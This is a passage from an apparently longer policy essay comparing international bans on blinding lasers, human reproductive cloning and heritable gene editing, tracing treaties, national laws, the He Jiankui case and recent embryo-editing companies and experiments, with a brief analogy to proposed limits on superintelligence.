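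The best evidence that the campaign had an effect is that the United States gave up more than the protocol required. Its lawyers had argued that the Laser Countermeasure System would stay legal under a ban of this kind, and its diplomats had bargained for wording that could protect it, but Perry's department cancelled it anyway. Doswald-Beck observed in 1996 that governments seemed to be following the protocol's general aim rather than its exact wording. Technical failure alone does not explain the timing of the cancellation, since the programmes had been failing for years and the army kept starting new ones.

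The behaviour of states outside the protocol gives the sceptics more support. In 1995 the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were all interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. All but Iraq are still outside the CCW, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the list kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. American officials reported in 2003 that North Korean troops had aimed a laser, possibly a ZM-87, at two army helicopters. But there is no public evidence that any of the four has fielded blinding lasers in numbers, although suitable lasers have become much cheaper. Human Rights Watch suggests that the stigma of the ban restrained even states that never joined it, but that is hard to believe of Syria under Bashar al-Assad, whose forces used nerve gas despite a much older and stronger taboo. Governments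 like his more likely held back because a blinding laser offered little advantage over a rifle.

The campaign probably determined when the American programme ended, and may have prevented a few thousand blinding lasers from reaching soldiers. It succeeded because Perry could find few senior officers willing to defend the weapons. If those officers had valued them as highly as laser rangefinders, which Perry called "absolutely vital", the United States would almost certainly have kept opposing a ban, and under the consensus rule there would have been no protocol.

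## Bans on human reproductive cloning

Reproductive cloning means creating a child who is a genetic copy of an existing or earlier person. Most bans on it are national laws that restrain doctors and private laboratories rather than armies. They also came at an earlier stage in the technology's development than the bans on blinding lasers or biological weapons did. When most of them passed, nobody had cloned a human embryo and kept it alive for a week.

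### Making Dolly

Almost every cell in an animal's body carries a full set of its DNA, but an adult cell uses only the parts it needs for its own job. Biologists did not know whether a cell from an adult mammal could be reset so that it would grow into a whole new animal. A team at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh showed that it could, by a method called nuclear transfer:

1. The team took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, grew them in a dish, and cut back their nutrients for five days so that they stopped dividing.
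2. It took an unfertilised egg from a second ewe and removed the part holding nearly all of the egg's own DNA.
3. It put an udder cell and the emptied egg together and applied pulses of electricity, which fused the two and made the egg start to develop as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. It kept the egg in the tied-off oviduct of another sheep for six days. If it had grown into an early embryo by then, the team moved it to the womb of the ewe that would carry it.

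*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) reports that the team made 277 fused eggs from the udder cells. Only 29 became embryos fit to transfer. The team put these into 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996.

Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 eggs. That figure became the best-known argument against trying to clone people, though it is not the best measure of the danger, because about nine in ten of the failures were eggs that never reached a womb. Other results in the same paper were more worrying, because similar losses in humans would mean late miscarriages and dead babies. The team had cloned sheep from adult, fetal and embryonic cells, and across the three groups it lost 62 per cent of the fetuses seen on ultrasound scans, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating.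 One of the lambs died within minutes of birth.

### The first bans

News of the cloning of Dolly the sheep broke on 23 February 1997. A few countries already had laws against human cloning, including Germany, whose Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbade cloning human embryos for any purpose. Other countries then hurried to pass their own.

President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days, asked private laboratories to hold back voluntarily, and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to advise him. Its members disagreed about much of the ethics. Some worried that a cloned child would feel less of an individual, or that parents would treat children as products, while others gave more weight to people's freedom to have children as they chose. They all agreed that the technique was too dangerous to try on a child, and the commission based its advice on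 that. Its *Recommendations of the Commission* proposed a federal law against attempting to create a child by nuclear transfer, which would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Research on animals, cells and DNA would continue as before.

In June 1997, Clinton sent Congress a bill on these lines, with a review after five years (*Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997). He called it a ban, but it was closer to a moratorium. A campaign group now called the ETC Group objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and would calm the public just long enough for industry to get ready. The objection points to a weakness in justifying a ban on safety alone, because the case for the ban weakens as the technique improves. Congress did not pass the bill.

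International bodies moved faster. In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), which cites reproductive cloning as an example of practices that "shall not be permitted". The declaration is not legally binding. A binding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), followed in January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being who is "genetically identical" to someone else, alive or dead.

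The protocol defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear genes. A clone also gets a little DNA from outside the egg's nucleus, so without this definition a defendant could have argued that the copy was not exact. The protocol does not define "human being". Its explanatory report leaves that to each country's law, so a state that protects embryos from the first day and a state that allows research on them could both sign.

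Only states that have joined the parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, can join the protocol. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 states that had ratified the convention by November 2025. Germany and the United Kingdom had not signed it, but their absence matters less because both have their own bans.

### Britain and the missing fertilisation

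Britain thought it already had a ban. Its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Soon after the news about Dolly, the licensing authority announced it would not license cloning as a treatment.

But the 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* describes how the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all cloning, asked a court to rule that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. A win would leave cloning unregulated and put pressure on Parliament to write a new law.

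In November 2001 the High Court agreed with the Pro-Life Alliance that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created in any way other than by fertilisation. The Alliance had wanted a new law, but not this one, because it did not stop scientists from cloning embryos for research. Higher courts later reversed the ruling and held that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along.

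The members of Parliament who wrote the 1990 definition described an embryo by the only method they knew of making one, much as the delegates of 1899 described gas weapons as projectiles. Parliament could correct the mistake in weeks, but treaties take longer to amend, and every party has to agree to the change.

### The United Nations negotiations

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. They had good reason to expect success. According to CBS News, almost all of the UN's 191 members wanted to forbid the cloning of babies. That December the General Assembly set up a committee to plan the negotiations.

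A second use of the same technique complicated the bans. Scientists hoped to clone an embryo from a patient's cell, grow it for five or six days and take stem cells that might become replacement tissue the patient's body would not reject. This is usually called therapeutic or research cloning. It destroys the embryo, which is never placed in a womb.

The United States, the Vatican and many Catholic and developing countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too. C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN* quotes an American delegate who called making cloned embryos in order to destroy them "an equal affront to human life and dignity". On this view, the narrow treaty was itself wrong, because a country that allowed cloned embryos but forbade anyone to implant them would in effect require their destruction. Nigeria added that the research would use huge numbers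 of human eggs and embryos, which poor countries would have to supply. Supporters of the wider ban also argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, anyone who wanted a cloned child would need only a willing woman and a doctor.

Countries with active research programmes replied that the treatments might save lives and that each state should decide for itself. Lorenzi, in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*, reported that 63 national science academies also backed a universal ban on cloned babies but not on research.

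By autumn 2003, delegates had two rival drafts, either of which would have started work on a treaty. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists their sponsors.

| | Costa Rican draft | Belgian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a child | Banned | Banned |
| Cloning embryos for research | Banned | Each state picks a ban, a moratorium or regulation |
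| Sponsors | 45, including the United States, Italy, Spain and Nigeria | 14, including Britain, China, Japan and Brazil |

On 6 November 2003, before either draft came to a vote, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the subject for two years. In the debate, recorded in a United Nations press release, Belgium supported postponing its own proposal, saying that a vote would be divisive and that the science might become clearer. India also supported the delay, saying that all states wanted to ban reproductive cloning but could not agree how. Uganda, a member of the Islamic group that had sponsored the Costa Rican draft, broke with the group and said that the matter was too urgent to wait.

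The motion to postpone passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Another 17 countries were absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Britain, France, Germany, China and Japan voted for the motion, and the United States voted against it. So the governments that wanted the narrow treaty helped stop the talks, apparently because they feared the broad version would win.

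One changed vote would have defeated the motion but probably would not have produced a useful treaty. When the General Assembly cut the delay to one year that December, Britain's deputy ambassador, Adam Thomson, said his country would neither negotiate nor sign a treaty that sought to ban research cloning everywhere. WWRN's *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year* reports that Thomson also said the Costa Rican side had "effectively destroyed the possibility of action" on the part that everyone agreed about. Britain would therefore have stayed out of a broad treaty, and so, probably, would most of the other countries where scientists were trying to clone human embryos.

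In November 2004 Italy proposed a declaration with no legal force, and delegates dropped both treaty drafts in favour of it. The declaration's central passage calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning to the extent that they are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government could read this as either condemning or permitting research cloning, and a diplomat told The Scientist (*UN bans reproductive cloning*) that the ambiguity was intentional.

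On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany and France, which had begun the UN effort to ban reproductive cloning, split, with Germany voting for the declaration and France against. Britain, China, Japan, South Korea and Sweden also voted no. They opposed reproductive cloning but would not endorse wording that others could use against cloning research in their laboratories.

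### How a dispute over scope sank the treaty

Each camp preferred no treaty to the other camp's treaty. This was reasonable, because the ban on reproductive cloning that both wanted was not urgent. Nobody was close to cloning a child in 2003, and most of the countries that could have done it had laws or regulators that would have obstructed it. Failing to agree therefore had few visible consequences for either camp.

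The Soviet Union had raised much the same objection as the Costa Rican side during the talks on biological weapons, fearing that a treaty on germs alone would make gas look acceptable, but it eventually gave way. It may have given way because it considered gas a separate and less pressing problem. Governments that regarded an embryo as a human life thought the narrow cloning treaty left out the greater wrong, so a promise to return to the subject later, which had reassured the countries worried about gas, could not satisfy them.

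The dispute soon mattered less, because researchers found a way to get most of what they had wanted from cloned embryos without using eggs or embryos. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 two teams did the same with human cells. UNESCO considered a cloning convention again between 2008 and 2011, but states did not negotiate one.

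Experience has also weakened the practical argument for the broad ban. The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws* describes how Australia, which had banned both kinds of cloning, changed its law in 2006 to license research on cloned embryos for up to fourteen days. It kept the ban on cloned children. Britain had allowed licensed research since 2001. No cloned child is known to have resulted from the research in either country.

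### The law now

The United States still has no federal law against cloning a child. Congress split in the same way as the United Nations. The House passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, and enough legislators on each side rejected the other's version to block both. Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws* described the deadlock in 2005, when Senator Sam Brownback was again proposing a broad ban. The Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics and fertility charity, pointed out that the Bush administration was asking the UN for a ban that it could not get through Congress.

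In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that any attempt to clone a child would need its permission, which it would not give at present. Several states, including California, also ban reproductive cloning.

Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the evidence does not show that nearly all do. Counts of these bans vary, and the careful ones are old. In the early 2000s the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, cited a UNESCO figure of fewer than 30 states with a ban. Pattinson and Caulfield surveyed thirty countries in *Variations and voids* (2004) and found that 23 had legislation on cloning, no two with the same rules. Israel, for instance, had a moratorium, while India had only guidelines. More countries have legislated since, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids reproductive cloning, though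 it binds member states only when they apply EU law. Lin writes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (2026) that most jurisdictions now prohibit it, though the Stanford law professor Henry Greely wrote in 2020 that many countries had never banned it.

### What people have tried

Greely (2020) recounts the early attempts in *Human reproductive cloning*. Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced that he would clone a person but seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

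The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid in 1997. It ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped it, then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced that the first cloned baby, Eve, had been born the day before, and by 2004 it claimed fourteen such births. A DNA test could easily have checked this, because a clone's DNA matches that of the person copied, but Clonaid refused to allow independent tests, and hardly anyone believes its claims.

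Serious scientists were meanwhile finding that cloning a human embryo, the first step, was hard. The South Korean researcher Hwang Woo Suk reported doing it in 2004, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it cloned monkey embryos in 2007, and it did not clone human embryos until 2013. Mitalipov wanted stem cells from the human embryos and did not try to start a pregnancy.

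In January 2018 a Chinese team led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. The team had transferred about 80 embryos, which led to six pregnancies and two live births. That rate of about one birth in 40 was no better than Dolly's one in 29, although the numbers are small and the species differ. The cells came from a fetus, and Futurism noted in 2026 that scientists had still cloned primates only from fetal cells, whereas people who imagine cloning themselves or a dead child would need the method to work with cells from someone already born.

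Since 1997, human cloning has advanced from an idea to a laboratory demonstration. Researchers have made cloned human embryos, and judging from cloning in monkeys, a few such embryos might survive to birth.

Commercial interest in human cloning has recently returned. In March 2026 R3 Bio, a Californian start-up backed by the billionaire Tim Draper, said it had raised money to make monkey "organ sacks", sets of organs that cannot feel, as an alternative to animal testing. MIT Technology Review then reported, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" that would serve people as spare bodies. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the magazine's evidence included a 2023 letter to stakeholders about "body replacement cloning" and a talk at a longevity event in Boston in September 2025.

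R3 Bio said that any allegation that it intended to create human clones was "categorically false". In a later statement, it said that it worked with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) observed that the company did not say in this second statement whether the press coverage was accurate. Nobody has reported that the company has cloned anything human.

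The existing bans might not cover a cloned human body grown without a working brain. The drafters of the Council of Europe's protocol left each country to define "human being", so whether the protocol covers such a body depends on the country's definition. A rule like Britain's in 2001, against placing a cloned embryo in a woman, would not cover a body grown in an artificial womb, if anyone ever built such a womb.

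In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore explained that Johnson had only had some of his cells reprogrammed into stem cells, by the kind of method that Yamanaka pioneered (*Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, 2026).

### Why there is no known cloned child

It is hard to credit bans with the absence of human reproductive cloning, because danger, stigma, weak demand and easier ways to have children could also explain it.

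The law probably made some difference. It closed Clonaid's American laboratory, and it deters licensed clinics, which have the eggs and equipment but also the most to lose. But it cannot be the main reason no one is known to have cloned a person. Clonaid moved abroad, and Mitalipov, who had the best technique in the world, worked in a country with no federal statute against it. Greely also notes that the laws have changed little since the early 2000s, when several people were publicly promising to clone someone. He has found no one who has announced a plan since 2013, when cloning a human embryo became possible.

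Danger better explains why respectable scientists have held back. At the success rate of the 2018 monkey cloning, one birth would take about 40 embryos placed in women, more eggs than that, and two failed pregnancies. No hospital would approve it. Stigma deters the same scientists, since anyone who tried would lose colleagues, grants and access to journals. Neither danger nor stigma would be expected to stop a cult or a billionaire seeking notoriety, and neither stopped Clonaid from trying. For most of this history, only people who lacked the skill to clone a child were willing to do it.

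People willing to try cloning have gone quiet as the technique has improved, probably because demand is weak. Most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. Cloning would help only people who cannot produce eggs or sperm and insist on a genetic tie to their child, or who want a copy of a particular person. The second group would be disappointed, because a clone is a younger twin with a life of its own. Greely doubts that the public has absorbed this, and calls the lack of interest "a real mystery". He suggests that gene editing may have drawn attention away from cloning because it offered a way to improve a child rather than just copy a parent.

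Gene editing provides the best check on these explanations. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, faced much the same stigma and serious medical risks when he edited human embryos, and in 2018 he announced that two girls had been born from them. Unlike would-be cloners, he had a tool that many laboratories could use and a benefit he could offer to parents.

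## Moratoria on heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that the change can pass to descendants. European governments wrote a treaty prohibiting it in 1997, fifteen years before scientists had a cheap tool for doing it. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Nobody else has announced such a birth since, but the tools have become more precise, and several companies now hope to use them.

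### How to edit an embryo

The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, combines a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that cuts DNA. The RNA matches the stretch of DNA the scientist wants to change, and the enzyme cuts there. When the cell repairs the cut, it often drops or adds a few DNA letters, which can disable the gene. To correct a gene instead, scientists supply a template with the right sequence, which the cell may copy during the repair.

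A laboratory can inject these parts into an egg together with the sperm or soon after fertilisation. Every cell in the body descends from the fertilised egg, so a fully successful edit reaches them all, including the child's eggs or sperm. A scientist who later co-founded an embryo-editing company estimated that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Gene therapies for patients already born routinely cost millions.

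The enzyme sometimes cuts other stretches of DNA that resemble the target, causing what biologists call off-target changes. Even when it cuts the correct place, the repair can go wrong. Zimmer (2026), writing in *The New York Times*, describes a 2020 experiment in which Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University cut a gene that causes blindness, to see whether embryos would repair it. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome that carried the gene.

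An embryo can also become a mosaic, in which only some cells carry the edit. A fertilised egg copies its DNA before it first divides, so it then holds four copies of most genes instead of two. If the tool edits three of the four, one of the two new cells will have two edited copies and the other only one. A clinic cannot reliably detect this because it can safely remove only a few cells for testing, usually from the outer layer, which forms the placenta rather than the child.

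### A treaty, national laws and a budget rider

The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, allows changes to a person's genome only for medical purposes, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants. Because the rule concerns aims, it still permits ordinary medicine such as cancer treatments, some of which damage a patient's sperm as a side effect. It would prohibit even a perfectly reliable edit intended to be heritable. Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not joined the convention and are not bound by it. In UNESCO's 1997 declaration, governments rejected cloning outright but wrote only that germline interventions "could be contrary to human dignity".

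Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Fewer countries had a policy on editing embryos purely for laboratory research. Twenty-three prohibited it and 11 explicitly allowed it. The survey included guidelines as well as laws, so not every prohibition it counted carries a criminal penalty.

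Britain's fertility regulator has licensed scientists to edit embryos for research, but they must destroy the embryos within fourteen days and may not place them in a woman, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Henry Greely. In 2024, South Africa's health research ethics council published guidelines with a section that many readers took as permitting heritable editing. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns, and a national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

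For about a decade, Congress has blocked clinical trials of heritable editing by attaching a rider of roughly 100 words, the Aderholt Amendment, to each year's spending legislation. The United States has no criminal law against heritable editing. An American company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, the drug regulator, which then has 30 days to object. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable change and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start and the trial cannot lawfully begin.

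The rider is in effect a one-year moratorium that lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft bill, but the full committee restored it. The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory work.

Patent holders also restrict heritable gene editing. Undark reports that the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several of the newest editing tools, forbids any use on the human germline in its written licences. Non-profit laboratories don't need a written licence for internal research, so this mainly restricts companies.

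### What scientists said in 2015, 2017 and 2019

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded that any clinical use of heritable editing would be "irresponsible" unless researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee's statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), encouraged laboratory research on embryos and recommended revisiting the question regularly. Its two conditions are close to those in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and neither statement named anyone to decide when the conditions had been met.

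*Human Genome Editing*, a February 2017 report from the US National Academies, listed ten conditions under which a regulator might permit trials. Among other things, the parents had to have no reasonable alternative, the edit had to prevent a serious disease by restoring a version of the gene already common in healthy people, and doctors had to follow the families for generations. The report called for continuing public debate but no longer required consensus. The position had moved since 2015 from prohibition with possible exceptions toward permission with conditions.

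In March 2019, four months after He Jiankui's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. According to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019), governments would voluntarily pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, and "five years might be appropriate". Each country could then make its own choice, provided it followed an open procedure.

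| | 2015 summit | 2017 US academies | 2019 call in *Nature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at the time | Irresponsible | Not yet ready for trials | Governments pledge to allow none |
| Public agreement needed | Broad societal consensus | Continuing public participation | Broad support within the country concerned |
| Procedure for a first use | Regulatory oversight | Approval under ten conditions | Public notice and international discussion, then a national decision |
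| End date | None | None | About five years |

Some leading scientists objected to the 2019 call. David Baltimore, the American biologist who had chaired the committees of the 2015 and 2018 summits, agreed that heritable editing was neither safe nor medically justified but saw no need for a moratorium. He had earlier called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, pointed out that many countries already forbade the practice, and feared that a formal moratorium would cut funding for useful research. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought that investigating and punishing He Jiankui would deter others more than a moratorium would.

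Eric Lander, who had signed the call, replied that the argument over the word was a distraction because the group mainly wanted governments to agree on what should happen next. He accepted that nobody could jail a country for breaking its pledge, but told Cohen, "You can enforce by international opprobrium."

O'Neill was right that the pledge would have prohibited little that was still legal, but it would also have set a procedure for ending the ban, including a duty to give notice before a first use. Governments never adopted it. The suggested five years would have run out in 2024, and a company that found a willing government today would not have to follow any agreed international process.

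### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Some people inherit a broken version of this gene and resist infection. The edit was meant to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid by ordinary means. The couples did not need it to have a healthy child, because a clinic can wash the virus out of sperm before fertilisation.

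Twin girls were born in autumn 2018, and a third child was born to another couple the following year. News of the twins broke on 25 November 2018, just before the second international summit, in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui presented the work. Scientists who later read parts of his unpublished manuscript found that the edits did not match the natural mutation. One twin apparently kept a working copy of the gene, which would leave her with little protection, and the data contained signs of mosaicism.

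In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the summit's organising committee called the first attempt at heritable gene editing irresponsible. It criticised the attempt's weak medical justification, poor design, failure to protect the people involved and secrecy. The committee also judged it time to define a "translational pathway" towards acceptable clinical trials.

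Cohen found that at least half a dozen scientists had learned of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy in advance and kept the information confidential at his request. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, expressed disapproval when he learned of the pregnancy and asked not to hear more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford later said that he had strongly advised against the plan. Neither made the information public, and it was not obvious whom they should have told. *Nature* afterwards proposed a system for scientists to report research that worried them.

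In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged an ethics certificate.

China's health ministry banned heritable gene editing in 2003, but its rules carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a law against practicing medicine without a license. An amendment to the criminal code, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

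He Jiankui told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that the three children were "healthy, beautiful babies", but Zimmer notes that nobody has independently evaluated them. The families' privacy is a good reason for this, but without an evaluation, the only human experiment so far has produced almost no usable evidence about safety.

### Did the norm fail?

Baltimore called the case "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". *Heritable consequences*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, adds that nobody had explicitly drawn the ethical line that He Jiankui was accused of crossing. That is only partly fair, because the 2015 committee had written that no proposed use yet met its conditions. But the 2017 report had described a route to approval, which a scientist could have read as encouragement.

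The norm failed to prevent He Jiankui's experiment, and the people who knew about it did not stop it either. The world learned of it early largely because he wanted recognition and had prepared publicity. A doctor who wanted only a paying customer might have gone unnoticed.

The response was much more effective. Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost at once, the Chinese government imprisoned him, and nobody has announced another birth in the eight years since. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he planned to produce edited babies, but he has not reported a pregnancy. He Jiankui has returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong.

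This record is more impressive than the absence of cloned children, because far more laboratories have the skill to edit an embryo than to clone one. But the law and the stigma only partly explain it. Egli's 2020 results gave even ambitious scientists a reason to wait, and few parents had any medical need for the procedure. The stigma still affects what scientists say. According to a 2026 column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, some privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so in public.

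The norm seems to have been unable to stop a determined insider, but it made imitating him riskier. That may be enough for a technology whose misuse harms a few children and perhaps their descendants, but not for superintelligence if, as the campaigners believe, a single breach could cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 27 May 2025 three bodies that represent the cell and gene therapy field called for a new ten-year global moratorium: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (which has more than 400 members), the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy. In *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025), they argue that heritable editing is unsafe, that patients have no compelling need for it and that the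 world lacks the rules to manage it.

The three bodies also proposed stronger enforcement than the 2019 group had proposed. They called for tighter national and international prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials.

Members of the groups calling for a ban on heritable gene editing develop treatments that edit patients' body cells, making changes that their children do not inherit. Regulators approved the first such CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. The groups' announcement warns that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. The industry therefore has a commercial reason to help prevent heritable editing and protect its legal, valuable use of the technology. This helps explain why companies are asking for a ban on something they could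 sell, though it does not make their safety argument wrong.

The three bodies repeated their position that November, after news reports about firms that wanted to edit embryos. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they wrote that the practice must remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. They also wanted data from several generations of monkeys or other primates. Monkeys take years to mature, so those studies alone could take more than ten years, and the halt could outlast the one requested in May.

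### The companies

In August 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled Manhattan Project, which according to Michigan Public (2025) was the first company to announce publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it is "solely focused on research", will operate only in the United States and will advance "only when safety thresholds are met". The new company says it will concentrate on severe inherited diseases and on reducing mosaicism and off-target changes.

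Tie has pointed to "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. Several states have passed these laws to give patients access to experimental treatments. They probably could not override a federal barrier, since federal law normally prevails over state law.

Preventive, another American start-up, says its goal is to find out whether new editing tools can correct devastating genetic conditions safely and responsibly. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in it. Undark cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Preventive was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

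Others are more open about wanting to improve children as well as prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio, a third company, asks on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry suggested that a well-funded group could go abroad and implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. The three bodies behind the moratorium thought it would take much more than a decade just to do the research needed to understand the risks. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, estimated in 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready, and saw "some naiveté" among people at some of the companies.

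### Egli's 2026 experiment

On 1 June 2026 Egli's laboratory posted results from a newer method, base editing. A base editor nicks one strand of the DNA and chemically changes a single letter without cutting the molecule in two. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team injected the editor into single-cell embryos and changed two sites. One was in PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the other controls genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

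The team then took the embryos apart and examined their cells. The chromosomes carrying the target genes were intact in all 117 cells it checked for chromosome damage, and it found no large deletions at either target. It found both kinds of damage when it used ordinary CRISPR-Cas9 at the same sites for comparison. About a third of the embryos that received the base editor as a protein developed normally to, or nearly to, the stage at which a clinic might freeze or transfer them. Unexpectedly, none did when the team instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor.

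Mosaicism remained a serious problem. Seven of the nine embryos that the team could check cell by cell were mosaics. Off-target changes depended heavily on the RNA guide. The guide for PCSK9 caused almost none, while the haemoglobin guide caused edits at 11 of 14 suspected sites elsewhere in the genome. At the worst site, about 37 per cent of the DNA readings contained the unwanted change. Jerabek and colleagues concluded that clinical use "remains premature".

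The experiment broke no rule because the team did not start a pregnancy. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of base editing at the University of California, San Diego, nevertheless thought it might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Komor called the work a gateway to enhancement. But a Cambridge team published its own base editing of human embryos that same month, to study how they develop, and the 2015 summit had endorsed this kind of research. Any unwritten agreement against it would therefore have been stricter than the summit's statement.

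In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026), the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler supports editing embryos in the laboratory but argues for a temporary moratorium on using them to start pregnancies. This would keep the line in the written rules between research and pregnancy, which is easy to define because an embryo is either in a womb or not. But the research that the line protects would also make such pregnancies possible.

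### Who would need it?

Most couples who risk passing on a disease can already use in vitro fertilisation, test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would be the only way to have a healthy child related to both parents if every embryo was certain to inherit the condition, which can happen when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit this description. A 2020 report by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society estimated that there might be as many as 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia in India, and potentially thousands with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.

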